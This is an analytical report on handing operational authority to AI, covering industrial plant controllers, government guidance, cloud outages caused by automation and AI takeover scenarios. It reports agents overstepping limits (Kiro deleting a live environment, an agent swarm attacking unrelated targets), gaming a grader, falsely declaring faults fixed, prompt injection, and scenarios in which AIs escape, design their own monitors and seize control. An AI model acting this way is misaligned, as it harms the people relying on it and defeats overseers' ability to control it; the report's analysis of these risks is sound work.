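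Every five minutes, the AI takes readings from thousands of sensors. Its neural networks predict how different combinations of actions would affect energy use and temperature, and it selects the combination that should use the least energy while staying within safety limits. The AI runs in the cloud and sends its instructions to the data centre, where the local control system checks them against its own limits before carrying them out.

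Google built eight safeguards into the system. The AI discards low-confidence actions, and operators write the constraints that its choices must satisfy. If the AI breaks a constraint, the system automatically switches to a neutral state. Operators can also turn off AI control at any time, and the site's ordinary rule-based automation then takes over. Google's fallback therefore relies less on operators' skills than the one at Yokkaichi does.

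Google stopped requiring prior approval because operators said the system's recommendations, though useful, took too much effort and supervision to carry out. The operators asked whether the system could get similar savings without their involvement. Users of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, also tend to stop approving each action as they gain experience. They can each do this by changing a setting, whereas Google made the decision for the whole system and added safeguards.

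The improvement in cooling efficiency grew from 12% at launch to around 30% nine months later. Google measured the energy needed for each unit of cooling, so a data centre's total electricity use would have fallen by much less. Gamble and Gao attribute the growth to the AI learning from more data. They compare the results with the site's past performance, which makes it hard to rule out other causes such as changes in weather or equipment.

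The AI also found methods that surprised the staff, such as using winter weather to produce colder water than usual. Google had kept the system within a narrow range of conditions, giving up some savings for safety, and planned to widen that range as the technology matured. Widening it would give the AI more authority even if the approval rules stayed the same.

### Gas and petrochemical plants

Newer projects give AI control of more variables at once. In 2025 Yokogawa and the Saudi oil company Aramco put several AI controllers in charge of acid gas removal at the Fadhili gas plant. This process uses a solvent containing amines to wash hydrogen sulphide and carbon dioxide out of natural gas. Circulating more solvent cleans the gas better but uses more energy. ACHEMA reports that the controllers continuously adjust the temperature, the amine concentration and the circulation rate.

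According to Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Aramco and Yokogawa announce major AI milestone*, the companies trained the controllers on a simulator, connected them to the plant's existing safety functions, and introduced them in three phases, each covering more of the process. In initial results, the plant used 10% to 15% less amine and steam and about 5% less electricity, and needed far fewer manual interventions. Aramco was still evaluating the system when it announced these figures. ACHEMA reports the saving in amine and steam as 15%.

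In OGN's interview *Yokogawa Global CoE drives industrial autonomy across hydrocarbon sector*, Yokogawa's regional head, Norinao Sato, says that "the human is never removed from the loop." He means that operators can override the AI at any time and that Yokogawa logs the AI's decisions. The AI still acts without prior approval, so this is closer to review by exception than to what the IT industry usually means by "human in the loop".

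| Trial | What the AI controls | Time under AI control | Fallback | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ENEOS Materials, Yokkaichi | Two valves on one column | 35 days, then over four years | Operators switch it off and use conventional control | 40% less steam than manual control |
| Google data centres | Cooling equipment | Some months by August 2018 | On-site rules take over | About 30% less energy per unit of cooling |
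| Aramco, Fadhili | Temperature, solvent strength and circulation | Evaluation under way | Operators override it; plant safety functions remain | 10–15% less amine and steam |

Automating a control room is a bigger step, because its operators deal with whatever goes wrong across a plant. Honeywell, another maker of control systems, tested AI agents for this job at a petrochemical plant that Borouge runs in Ruwais, Abu Dhabi. Hydrocarbon Engineering's *Honeywell introduces Experion Cognition for Borouge International* describes software that detects and deals with abnormal situations before they develop. In pilots, one component predicted alarms five to ten minutes ahead on average, according to ChemXplore's *Honeywell launches Experion Cognition for autonomous control rooms at Borouge Ruwais*.

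A warning ten minutes early gives an operator time to act but requires no delegated authority. Borouge's platform also makes some decisions automatically. There is much less evidence for its benefits than for those of the ENEOS controller. Indian Chemical News' *Borouge rolls out industry first AI autonomous operations at Ruwais* (2026) reports only that efficiency could rise by up to 20% and operating costs fall by up to 15%.

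ACHEMA reports that AI has run a production line at the Dormagen polyester plant of Covestro, a German chemical company, since June 2024, from accepting orders and planning production to manufacturing and logistics. The products and recipes on such a line change frequently, so the AI can't rely on one steady state as the AI at Yokkaichi does. ACHEMA gives no results for the line and doesn't describe its fallback.

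### Fully autonomous by 2030

These systems are much narrower than the autonomous plants that companies expected. The research firm Omdia surveyed 504 decision-makers in industries such as oil, chemicals and power in June and July 2020, and 64% of them expected fully autonomous operations by 2030 (Yokogawa, 2020).

The survey used a scale from 0 to 5, much like the one for telecom networks. Yokogawa's *The Outlook for the Shift to Industrial Autonomy* (2020) defines Level 2 as people and automation sharing the work, with people responsible for safety. At Level 3 a plant has some autonomous equipment, which people coordinate. At Level 5 the whole operation is autonomous and connected with its supply chain. Control Global's *Two-thirds of process firms expect autonomous operations* reports that 1% of respondents expected to reach Level 5 in 2020, 19% by 2023 and 64% by 2030. Yokogawa sponsored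 the survey, but its *Symbiotic autonomy in the process industry* calls Level 5 "a highly idealised state".

At first, they also expected fast progress. About 28% already had significant automation of most decisions in 2020, and 67% expected to have it by 2023. No later survey asked the same question, but it is very unlikely that 19% had reached Level 5 by then. In March 2023, Yokogawa announced that ENEOS had adopted the AI for one column, and called this the world's first formal adoption of reinforcement learning for direct control of a plant. A plant could become autonomous with other technology, but it would still need to automate the difficult jobs that operators did by hand.

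A more recent measure comes from a poll at the November 2025 conference of NAMUR, an association of companies that use automation in the process industry. ACHEMA reports that most participants in the poll placed themselves at Level 2 of a similar scale. ifak's *Participation in NAMUR General Assembly 2025* (2025) gives the meeting's theme as "Milestones towards Autonomous Plants" and its attendance as 650. Attendees probably work for companies more interested in autonomy than average, so the typical plant may be no higher than Level 2. *The road from automation to autonomous systems*, an article by the engineering company ABB, puts the technology for running plants between Levels 2 and 3.

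Control Global's *Energy, chemicals industries race to fully automate* reports on a survey published in March 2026 by Schneider Electric, which sells industrial automation. The 400 energy and chemical executives surveyed rated their companies' autonomy at 3.52 out of 5 on average and aimed for 4.02 by 2030. Schneider divides the first figure by five to get "70% autonomy". By that method, a plant at Level 1 would be 20% autonomous even if people made every important decision. The levels are ranked, but the distance between them isn't fixed, so the percentage doesn't measure how much of the work machines do alone.

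According to Gear Technology India's *Schneider Electric Releases Global Autonomous Maturity Report*, 31% of respondents in the same survey described their companies as "fully autonomous", but only 8% did so in Britain. Even 8% is hard to believe if "fully autonomous" means a plant that runs without people. Some executives were probably thinking of their most advanced unit, as telecom operators do when they rate one scenario at Level 4. Region may also explain part of the gap between the two surveys, since Schneider's sample included the Gulf and Asia, where respondents gave the highest ratings, while NAMUR's members are mainly European.

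Some of the industry's targets are more modest. ACHEMA argues that the highest level of autonomy isn't always the most economical goal. A plant that makes many products in small batches may gain little from removing its operators entirely. ACHEMA also reports that BASF is moving a "high double-digit number" of its plants towards autonomy, but doesn't give a level.

### What governments advise

Official guidance is more cautious than the roadmaps. In December 2025, nine government agencies from seven countries published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*, a document from CISA, the US agency for cyber security and critical infrastructure. The guidance is voluntary, unlike the EU's AI Act, and covers machine learning, large language models (the kind behind chatbots) and AI agents.

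CISA and its partners write that AI such as large language models "almost certainly should not" make safety decisions in operational technology, because it can be unreliable and invent plausible but false information. Safety here means preventing physical harm to people and property. An AI agent that decided whether to shut down a reactor would clearly go against this advice.

CISA's guidance is less clear on smaller models. It lists predictive models inside local controllers among the established or potential uses of AI, with one purpose being to maintain "a known safe state." Such a model might keep a pump within its normal range. The guidance doesn't forbid this, but it keeps people responsible for safety and recommends having a way to bypass or replace any AI system that fails.

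For ordinary control, the agencies advise operators to "limit" what AI does without a human in the loop. They don't prohibit unsupervised control, but warn that problems can escalate before operators notice them. Where AI changes the control logic, they recommend safety thresholds, independent sensors and points at which a person can intervene. They also want AI-controlled processes to be able to return to conventional automation or manual control.

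The ENEOS controller satisfies much of this advice. It has fixed limits, independent interlocks and an off-switch, and it acts slowly enough for an operator to notice a developing problem. The agencies share the concern about its dependence on manual skill, warning that staff who rely on AI may forget how to run equipment without it.

Google's cooling system fits the agencies' advice less well. The agencies prefer that a plant send data out to the AI without giving the AI a permanent connection back in. An AI in the cloud needs such a connection to control anything, and attackers could use it too. Google runs both the cloud and the data centres, which reduces the risk. But for a water company that buys AI from an outside supplier, following the advice would mostly limit cloud-based AI to giving recommendations.

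CISA also observes that plants typically use predictive models for operations and large language models for business tasks, sometimes using data exported from the plant. The AI that controls valves and the AI that handles IT incidents are therefore mostly different technologies.

### From two valves to a general agent

The ENEOS controller outputs two numbers, and engineers set limits on each in advance. They can simulate the worst settings within those limits and check that the interlocks would respond in time. Nobody can list the worst cases in the same way for an agent such as Microsoft's Azure SRE Agent with Privileged permissions, because it can run any command its permissions allow, in any order.

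A plant controller also gets quick feedback. Sensors show whether the level has risen or fallen, and the next adjustment can correct a small mistake. IT agents often lack such a clear signal. In the Incident-Arena tests, they frequently declared a fault solved when the service had not recovered. Later adjustments also cannot correct some of their actions, such as deleting a database.

IT has few equivalents of a plant's physical safety system. A company can restrict an agent's permissions, but those restrictions are part of the computer system the agent is working on, so an agent with enough access may be able to change them. The ENEOS controller can't rewrite an interlock by moving a valve. A company can also keep backups, but they help only after the damage, which a safety system is supposed to prevent.

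The valve controller reads sensor measurements, so an attacker would have to falsify those to mislead it. An agent based on a language model reads logs, tickets and messages, any of which may contain text that an attacker wrote to redirect it. CISA lists this attack, called prompt injection, among the risks of AI in plants.

Four years of safe operation at Yokkaichi is therefore weak evidence that an agent can safely run a company's servers. It is better evidence that a company can delegate a repetitive job with a measurable result, once it has tested the AI in simulation and then against experienced staff. Some IT work fits that description. For example, an Itential agent whose only tool is a tested workflow for replacing security certificates is more like the valve controller than Azure's agent with broad permissions.

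Narrow controllers could still have a lot of authority collectively. A plant with fifty of them might need very few operators during normal running, even if each controlled only a couple of valves. The controllers could also cause trouble together while each stayed within its own limits, for example if several units drew more from the same steam supply at once. Fadhili's controllers coordinate their actions, and Aramco and Yokogawa introduced them one part of the process at a time, which gave engineers a chance to find such conflicts while they were small.

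## Outages caused by automation, and what operators did next

Industrial controllers and the scripted automation behind large cloud services can both cause trouble through their interactions, even when each component stays within its own limits. In three well-documented outages in 2025 and 2026, software with broad permissions damaged a live service. The companies responded by restricting the software or the people using it, but none announced a lasting return to manual work. Only one of the outages involved an AI agent, and the agent's maker denies that AI was the cause.

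### An empty address at AWS

DynamoDB is a database service that AWS sells to customers and also uses to run many of its own services. Programs look up its network address in DNS. DynamoDB needs hundreds of thousands of DNS records in each region, and software updates them constantly as machines are added, fail or get busier.

AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* describes two programs that do this work. The Planner writes a plan listing the machines that should receive traffic and the share each should get. The Enactor puts the plan into effect by changing the DNS records. AWS ran three independent copies of the Enactor so that updates would continue if one failed. Late on 19 October 2025, two of the copies collided in the Northern Virginia region:

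1. The first copy confirmed that its plan was newer than the one in force. It then fell far behind because it had to keep retrying its updates.
2. The Planner kept writing newer plans, and the second copy quickly applied one of them.
3. The first copy, relying on its earlier check, overwrote the new plan with its own, which by then was very old.
4. The second copy ran its routine clean-up of very old plans and deleted the one that the first copy had just put into effect.

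DynamoDB's main address in the region now led to no machines. Craig Howard, who works on DynamoDB, said in a conference talk (transcribed by Kazuya in *AWS re:Invent 2025*) that the next plan would normally have repaired the record. But each update also saved a pointer to the plan it replaced, so that engineers could undo the change, and the code couldn't handle a pointer to a plan that no longer existed. Every copy of the Enactor was stuck, and engineers had to restore the records by hand.

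Operators identified the problem after 50 minutes and finished the repair after a little over two and a half hours. One alarm pointed directly to the cause, but hundreds were going off, and operators took 15 minutes to find it. Many of the repair tools had also been designed on the assumption that the Enactor would be working.

AWS had added every feature involved to improve reliability, including the spare copies, the clean-up and the pointer for undoing changes, according to Surfing Complexity's *aws reinvent talk on their oct 25 incident* (2025), a blog post about Howard's talk. AWS built a mathematical model of the system afterwards and found that the original design was correct and that small later changes had introduced the flaw. A careful review of the original design would therefore not have prevented the outage. A company that checks its automation only once, before giving it authority,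 could miss a fault of this kind.

The outage then spread through other automation. EC2, AWS's service for renting virtual servers, tracks its physical servers with a program that depends on DynamoDB. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to re-register so many servers at once that its attempts timed out and went back into the queue. AWS had no established procedure for this, so engineers limited new requests and restarted some of the machines running the program.

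New virtual servers then started before their network settings had reached them. Working machines failed health checks, and an automatic failover system took some capacity out of service in response. Constellation Research's *AWS delivers outage post mortem* concluded that "self-healing did just the opposite". Engineers switched the failover off at 9:36 am, which ended the connection errors, and switched it back on at 2:09 pm.

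Meanwhile, AWS had switched off DynamoDB's DNS automation worldwide, because the same collision could have happened in any region. Howard said AWS could freeze the records because it adds capacity to DynamoDB weeks or months before the capacity is needed. Engineers had a validated fix by 22 October and installed it in one region by the 24th. The automation was running again everywhere by the 28th, eight days after the outage. AWS had also promised to add extra protection against incorrect plans before restarting it.

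During the investigation, engineers used Amazon Q, AWS's AI assistant, to search the logs, build the mathematical model and compare it with the code in production. It found inconsistencies that led them to the flaw. It also wrongly presented a failure at 6:49 UTC as the event they were looking for, when the outage had begun at 6:48 and caused that failure. The agents in the SREGym tests made a similar mistake by taking the first plausible anomaly for the cause. But at AWS, engineers evaluated the assistant's findings before they changed anything.

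### A clean-up job at Cloudflare

Cloudflare runs a network that carries traffic for other companies' websites and applications. Some customers bring their own blocks of internet addresses, and Cloudflare announces to the rest of the internet that it can deliver traffic to those addresses. If it withdraws the announcement for a block, nobody can reach the addresses in it.

Cloudflare's staff used to remove customers' blocks by hand on request. *Cloudflare outage on February 20, 2026* (Tuber and Trumic, 2026) explains that the company automated this work because it considered manual steps so close to production risky. The new job regularly requested the blocks awaiting deletion from a server, then deleted them. Its request included the label "pending_delete" without a value. The server treated the empty value as if the label were missing and returned every customer's blocks, and the job began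 to delete them all.

The job started at 17:56 UTC. Engineers noticed failures on one of Cloudflare's own websites at 18:13, and one of them found the job and stopped it at 18:46. In those 50 minutes, the job withdrew about 1,100 of 4,306 blocks, or roughly 22 a minute. At that rate, it would have withdrawn the rest in under two and a half more hours.

Stopping the job was much faster than repairing the damage. Engineers restored about 800 blocks by around 20:20, but about 300 others had also lost their service settings and stayed offline until 23:03. Laravel (2026), which hosts web applications on addresses that Cloudflare announces, could not use Cloudflare's suggested remedy because Laravel's blocks were locked in a withdrawn state. Cloudflare gives the total duration as 6 hours and 7 minutes, but its timeline shows just over five hours.

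Cloudflare had tested the steps a customer would follow to remove a block, but not what would happen if the job changed customers' data without a request. Software can therefore pass every test of its supervised use without being tested in the use where it has the most authority.

The job behind Cloudflare's outage of 20 February 2026 was part of a programme to make the company's changes safer. Surfing Complexity's *Quick takes on Feb 20 Cloudflare outage* (2026) notes that it automated a dangerous step that operators had previously done by hand. The step was dangerous because it could withdraw addresses. The automated job could still withdraw them, but no longer involved an operator who would have seen how long the list of addresses was.

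Cloudflare stopped running the job on a schedule but still intended to automate the work. Tuber and Trumic describe plans for a "circuit breaker" that would halt any process making changes too quickly or too broadly, and for snapshots that would let engineers restore a working state almost immediately. Cloudflare later announced on its *post mortem* page that it had finished a major engineering effort, including safer configuration changes and more automated safeguards.

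### Kiro and the deleted environment

A much smaller, disputed outage affected AWS Cost Explorer, which customers use to track their cloud spending, in one region in mainland China in December 2025. The Financial Times, citing four people familiar with the matter, reported in February 2026 that Kiro, Amazon's AI coding agent, had deleted and rebuilt the environment it was working on (summarised in The Decoder's *AWS AI coding tool decided to "delete and recreate" a customer-facing system*). Amazon published a rebuttal.

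| | Financial Times | Amazon |
|---|---|---|
| Cause | Engineers let Kiro make changes, and it chose to "delete and recreate the environment" | User error: a misconfigured role gave the engineer broader permissions than expected |
| Length | 13 hours | "Brief" |
| Approval | Nobody else had to approve the change | Kiro asks for authorisation by default |
| Second incident | Another outage involved Amazon Q Developer, an AI coding tool | It did not happen in AWS |

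Both sides accept that Cost Explorer went down in December, that an AI tool was involved, that the permissions were too broad, and that AWS then required peer review for production access. Amazon called the involvement of AI tools "a coincidence". GeekWire reported that Amazon later said the second incident happened in another part of the company.

Amazon rejects the label "AI", but its explanation is still about delegated authority. According to the Financial Times, AWS treated its AI tools as an extension of the engineer and gave them the same permissions. If an engineer's role is too powerful by mistake, an agent using that role also has authority that nobody meant to give it. The misconfigured role made the deletion possible, but the agent's choice of remedy would explain why it happened. As Amazon argues, an engineer with the same role could have deleted the environment by hand, but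 the engineer might not have thought that a sensible repair.

It is still unclear whether an engineer approved the deletion. If Kiro asked and the engineer agreed, then prior approval failed as a safeguard. If the engineer had told Kiro not to ask, then Kiro had delegated authority and used it badly. A senior AWS employee told the Financial Times that engineers had let the agent resolve the issue "without intervention", which suggests the second possibility. Amazon's statement that Kiro asks by default does not settle the question, because users can change the default. AWS promises detailed public reports only for outages with broad and significant impact, and this one presumably did not qualify.

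Amazon had a similar dispute in March 2026, after a series of outages on its shopping website and app. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports that internal documents first named "Gen-AI assisted changes" as a factor in a "trend of incidents", but that the reference was gone before the meeting about the incidents. Amazon said that only one incident involved AI, that AI did not cause it, and that its systems had let a user error do more damage than they should have. Amazon again blamed permissions and limits, which a company can tighten whether a person or an AI makes the mistake.

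### The ten largest outages of 2026

*The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026* (Haranas, 2026), published by the trade publication CRN, attributes most of the outages to software bugs, hardware limits and cooling problems. The table sorts them by whether automation started the outage, spread it or hindered recovery. Several are unclassified for lack of an account of how the failure unfolded.

| Outage | What started it | Part played by automation |
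|---|---|---|
| Microsoft, November | Software defect under heavy load | Spread it |
| AWS, Middle East, March | Drone strikes | None apparent |
| Cloudflare, February | Clean-up job | Started it |
| Google Cloud, London, October | Underground cable fault | Blocked recovery |
| AWS, US East, May | Cooling failure | Not classified |
| Microsoft 365, probably January | Not classified | Not classified |
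| Microsoft, back-to-back outages | Not classified | Not classified |
| Anthropic's Claude, August | Not classified | Not classified |
| Google's Gemini | Not classified | Not classified |
| Verizon, US mobile network | Not classified | Not classified |

The November outage at Microsoft shows how automation can spread a fault that it didn't start. According to Microsoft's *Post Incident Report* (2026), the servers that connect users to its email service had a hidden defect that made them stop responding under heavy load. On 12 November, the load on these servers rose because planned maintenance had reduced capacity, traffic from the Teams chat service had moved to them, and North America was at its daily peak. Microsoft says its systems would normally have coped with all three together.

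Microsoft blamed an email outage on a software defect introduced by a July update, and maintenance had removed 14% of capacity, according to Slashdot's *Microsoft Blames Monster Email Outage On Software Defect Introduced In July Fix* (2026). With 14% of the servers gone, each remaining server carries about 16% more traffic (1 ÷ 0.86 ≈ 1.16). As servers failed, the service automatically redistributed their traffic, presumably to the servers that still worked. Each failure makes the next more likely, because the load on the remaining servers grows and doubles once half of all the servers are out. More than 80% of the affected servers eventually stopped responding.

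Microsoft's Charles Lamanna described the underlying fault as "lock contention", according to Kelly (2026) in *Microsoft 365 outage*. This usually means that parts of a program are waiting for access to the same resource. Endicott (2026) adds in *Microsoft's Outlook outage came down to a perfect storm* that a system meant to contain the failure did not work. Constantin (2026) reports in *Microsoft blames its Microsoft 365 outage on a dormant July bug* that the outage reached 74 countries, and Haranas reports that it lasted over 24 hours.

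A cable fault cut the main power supply to one of Google's data centres in London. Google found a misconfiguration in the programmable logic controller, a small industrial computer that operates electrical equipment. The controller did not check both the low voltage and the physical position of a circuit breaker. This was a failure in operational technology, which is supposed to protect the systems that depend on it. Power did not return immediately, and the outage disrupted services for about six hours, affecting banks, courts and hospitals.

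Another Microsoft outage resembles Cloudflare's. PGH Networks' *Microsoft Blames the Latest M365 Outage on a Maintenance Bug*, an IT company's summary of press reports, describes a flaw in the system that handles Microsoft's network maintenance requests. The software withdrew network routes from far more devices than the maintenance required. In both cases, the software applied a legitimate action to too many targets, as Google's automation did when it wiped a whole storage cluster. Limiting how many targets a program may change at once would have reduced the damage in all three cases.

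No AI agent is blamed in the accounts of the classified outages, but this is weak evidence that agents are safe. The list includes only the largest outages, which come from software that can affect millions of people, and few agents have that much reach. The Cost Explorer failure was far too small to make the list. If companies give agents the permissions that DNS updaters and clean-up jobs already have, agents' mistakes could cause outages just as large.

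The list also includes AI services. Claude and Gemini both had outages, and Microsoft's November outage disrupted its Copilot assistant and affected OpenAI and Anthropic. An operations agent that runs on one of these models could stop working during the outage it was supposed to repair. AWS designed the Enactor with as few dependencies as possible to avoid this problem. *The 10 Biggest Cloud Outages Of 2026 (So Far)* (Millward, 2026) reports that Corey Kirkendoll, who runs an IT company in Texas, advised customers never to let one AI vendor become "a single point of failure".

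### Rushed patches for flaws that AI found

AI can also contribute to outages without having any authority. In November 2026, Bank of America, Wells Fargo and JPMorgan Chase had outages in the same week, as did an internal communications system at the US National Security Agency (NSA). Forlini (2026) reports in *'A failure of implementation'* that a spokesperson for Senator Mark Warner's team linked the outages to badly installed security patches. AI models now find software flaws much faster, and companies are hurrying to fix them before attackers can use them. The Washington Sun reported that bank chief executives and the NSA gave Congress the same explanation.

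This evidence is second-hand, and a bank may prefer to blame a flood of patches rather than its own testing. But people who work in security describe the same pressure. Cliff Steinhauer of the National Cybersecurity Alliance said teams "don't always have time to fully test every update". Nikesh Arora, who runs Palo Alto Networks, blamed some recent outages on a "deluge of patches", although his company benefits when customers worry about security.

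People approved the changes in these cases, but that did not prevent the damage. Amit Shah, who runs an AI company, said that the person approving a patch sees a recommendation but not the systems the patch will affect. Human approval helps only if the approver has the time and information to refuse a change.

Bank of America hired 1,000 contractors to join 3,000 of its own staff in fixing flaws exposed by Anthropic's Mythos model. A company that can't hire thousands may instead let agents test and install patches without approval. Steinhauer expects the number of patches to peak and then fall as companies fix the underlying problems. If so, the pressure to delegate may be temporary, although companies might keep the arrangements they made during the rush.

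### People cause outages too

Amazon argued in its defence that a person or any other tool could have made the same mistake. That is true, and requiring human approval would bring little benefit if people made just as many mistakes. Cloudflare automated its deletions because people make mistakes too.

The best-known outage statistics don't separate failures caused by automation from those caused by human error. In a 2026 survey by the Uptime Institute, a research firm that studies data centres, 57% of operators said their most recent major outage cost more than $100,000, as Haranas reports, but that figure covers outages of every cause. A report by Splunk, a monitoring company owned by Cisco, attributes 43% of downtime events to network and IT environment problems, 30% to cyber security and 24% to application or infrastructure failures, according to Millward. The first group could include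 both mistyped commands and faulty scripts.

Even a reliable count of human and automated errors would be incomplete, because an automated error can do far more damage. If Cloudflare's staff had removed the wrong block once in every 100 requests, they would have had to handle 110,000 requests to withdraw 1,100 blocks by mistake, and customers would probably have complained long before then. The automated job withdrew that many in 50 minutes. A company should therefore compare the expected damage, which is the chance of a mistake multiplied by how much it affects.

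Nobody could update hundreds of thousands of DNS records by hand as quickly as AWS needs. Without automation, DynamoDB would respond more slowly to broken machines, and customers would see more small failures. AWS managed without automatic updates partly because it had to do so for only eight days. Human error is therefore a strong argument against returning to manual work, but it does little to weaken the case for limits on speed and scale, which would catch mistakes by both people and software.

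AI may also make more mistakes than the people it replaces. Amazon said it had seen no evidence that errors were more common with AI tools. CodeRabbit, which sells automated code review, examined 470 proposed changes to open-source software and found about 1.7 times as many issues in the AI-written code as in the human-written code, as Nolan reports. CodeRabbit has a commercial interest in that result, and most issues in code never cause an outage. The study dates from December 2025, so it is weak evidence about the models of late 2026.

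### What operators changed

After the outages, companies put limits on scripted automation and added human review where an agent was involved.

| Software | Immediate response | Later change | Does a person now approve each action? |
|---|---|---|---|
| AWS's DNS updater | Switched off worldwide | Running everywhere again after eight days, with the flaw fixed | No |
| AWS's load-balancer failover | Switched off for four and a half hours | Restored; AWS planned a limit on how much capacity it can remove | No |
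| Cloudflare's clean-up job | Stopped and taken off its schedule | Cloudflare planned a circuit breaker and faster rollback | Unclear |
| Kiro at AWS | Unclear | Mandatory peer review for production access | A second person reviews access |

The different responses make sense because engineers can find the flaw in a script, fix it and check the new version against a model of the system. They can't fix an agent's judgement in the same way, so they have to restrict what the agent can do. However, four cases, all described by the companies responsible, are too few to establish a general pattern. Amazon's rule covers access to production, so it probably also restricts engineers who don't use AI.

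Under Gartner's four levels of autonomy, the change at AWS looks like a demotion from acting alone to acting with approval. Gartner expects 40% of enterprises to demote or decommission autonomous agents by 2027. OpenAI similarly tightened restrictions after its agents compromised its research infrastructure. People at both companies could still use agents after these changes.

Eight months after the Cost Explorer outage, AWS for the first time let its operations agent make approved changes for customers. The agent's permissions are narrow and temporary, which avoids the problem Amazon blamed for the outage, where an agent could use every permission in an engineer's overly broad role.

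There is less evidence about how individuals react. Alexey Grigorev, an engineer, was updating a website with Claude Code when it deleted the live system, including a database with years of course data. A setup mistake on his new laptop had made the live system look safe to remove. He recovered the data with help from AWS and wrote that he had "over-relied on the AI agent" by letting it both plan and carry out the changes. He lost more trust in this way of using the agent than in the agent itself, telling Nolan that AI assistants "are great" and urging others to adopt safeguards.

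One person's reaction can't show how most people respond, and people who speak to reporters may be unusually reflective. Surveys haven't measured these responses well either. The share of VentureBeat's respondents allowing or planning unreviewed production changes fell from 75% to 56% in a month, but the cause is unknown. A useful study would follow the same teams before and after an agent's mistake and record which permissions they changed and when, if ever, they changed them back.

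Mandatory review may also weaken over time. An Amazon engineer told Nolan that people are becoming so reliant on AI that "they stop reviewing the code altogether".

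## What takeover scenarios assume an AI must control

In the AWS and Cloudflare outages, engineers could stop the software causing the damage, and they restored what it had broken. Takeover scenarios describe an AI that has unintended goals and that people can no longer stop. In some scenarios, people give the AI all the authority it needs because it is useful, while in others it takes access that nobody gave it. Two of the most detailed scenarios include both.

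### Authority that people give away

In *What failure looks like* (2019), AI safety researcher Paul Christiano rejects the usual picture of a powerful AI that surprises its creators and quickly overcomes everyone else, and tells two connected stories instead.

In the first scenario, nobody plans a takeover. Machine learning is good at reaching goals that people can measure, such as reducing reported crimes, and much worse at goals they can't, such as preventing crime. Automated policing could therefore reduce complaints by hiding its own failures. Christiano expects similar distortions in companies and legislatures. People would get richer for a while, and they might never all agree that something had gone wrong. A country that slowed down would fall behind economically and militarily.

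The second story adds AIs that seek influence. Training selects for AIs that perform well, and an AI that wanted influence would have a reason to perform well because good work earns it more responsibility. Performance alone therefore can't distinguish it from an AI that simply does its job. Christiano doesn't know how often training would produce influence-seeking AIs, but he considers it very plausible that it would by default.

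These AIs would at first gain influence by providing useful services and sensible advice. Eventually, people would depend on them so heavily that they could not recover if many failed at once, which Christiano calls a "correlated automation failure". He expects it to begin during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack. A few systems would misbehave, the disruption would cause others to fail, and the influence-seeking ones would stop cooperating because they now had more to gain from controlling the aftermath. The AWS outage also spread from one automated system to another, but AWS could manage without its DNS automation while engineers fixed it.

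Christiano also describes a quieter ending, in which a military leader gives an order and nothing happens. The leader's forceful response fails too, because it depends on the same automated institutions. People have already put AIs to work in the police, the civil service and the armed forces, so the AIs have nothing left to seize and only have to stop obeying.

Kulveit and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that people could lose their influence over society's main systems through steady, incremental progress, even if no AI is hostile or disobedient and there is no single breakthrough. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) outlines one such path: AI replaces workers, people lose the income that gave them a say in the economy, and eventually they can't afford basic needs. This isn't strictly a takeover scenario, because no AI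 has to seek control. People might keep the legal right to switch the machines off but lack the economic or political power to enforce it.

### Access that an AI takes

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, described a danger that depends much less on anyone's consent. His essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) responded to an attack by a swarm of OpenAI's agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. According to Amodei, the agents attacked targets unrelated to their task, sacrificed themselves for the success of the group, and tried to hack the software that was grading them. He worries that within 6 to 12 months a more capable swarm, no better aligned, could take over the entire internet with a lasting botnet (a network of hijacked computers) and cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

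This is narrower than Christiano's scenarios. Amodei doesn't describe the swarm governing anything, and a botnet might be very hard to remove but still not be permanent. His larger concern is that the damage would keep growing if AI became more powerful without better safeguards.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* includes a fictional story that ends in human extinction. In the story, an AI named Sable copies itself onto computers that its developer doesn't control. Yudkowsky and Soares put little weight on the story's details. They mainly argue that an opponent much more intelligent than people would find some way to win, even if nobody can predict how.

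In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined* (2022), on his blog Cold Takes, Holden Karnofsky also considers a world in which people deliberately limit human-level AI to a small share of the available computers. He argues that a single AI could exploit weak security to make a few copies of itself, then use money and human helpers to obtain more computers. He thinks this world could be more dangerous in many ways than one full of AIs, because the first AI to escape would have little competition for servers. If he is right, a company that gives its agents very little authority protects itself against their mistakes but does much less to prevent a takeover that starts elsewhere.

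### Scenarios that combine the two

Karnofsky's main scenario begins with people deploying AI everywhere because it is profitable. He sets aside the question of why AIs would turn against people and asks only whether they could win. They would not need to be more intelligent than people, he argues, because there would be so many of them. He bases the number on estimates of the computing power needed to train the first human-level AI (10³⁰ operations) and to run it (10¹⁴ operations a second):

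10³⁰ ÷ 10¹⁴ = 10¹⁶ seconds, or about 300 million years

The computers used for training could therefore run about 300 million copies for a year, a number equal to roughly 6% of the world's working-age population. The figure depends on both estimates. If running the AI took ten times as much computing, they could run 30 million copies, still far more than the number of people any company employs.

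In Karnofsky's scenario, AIs mostly behave well while their numbers and responsibilities grow. He compares them to a population before a revolution, which doesn't attack until it sees a chance of winning. Wide deployment isn't enough for a takeover, because most of the servers would be in a few places that people could shut down once they realised what was happening. The AIs therefore need what he calls a headquarters, a place where they can run computers and build equipment without the risk of shutdown. They might get it through human allies, or by hiding what they are doing from the company that runs them.

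The most detailed account of a handover is *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland, Larsen and colleagues, 2025). It follows a fictional American company, OpenBrain, whose AI models increasingly do its research. The main steps towards takeover in the "race" ending are these:

1. In mid-2027, OpenBrain starts to consult its model Agent-3 on strategy. Managers are sceptical at first but trust it more as its short-term advice turns out well.
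2. By September, its successor, Agent-4, largely runs the company's daily operations and handles its cyber security. OpenBrain chose it because it is an excellent hacker and the company fears Chinese spies.
3. Researchers find signs that Agent-4 is secretly working against them. An oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using it, because a Chinese rival is only two months behind.
4. Agent-4 designs Agent-5 to serve Agent-4's interests. Agent-5 then designs much of the system that monitors it, and supplies the committee with evidence that it deserves more autonomy.
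5. By mid-2028, Agent-5 controls all of OpenBrain's computers and advises the government. It still needs permission for major decisions, but people almost always give it.
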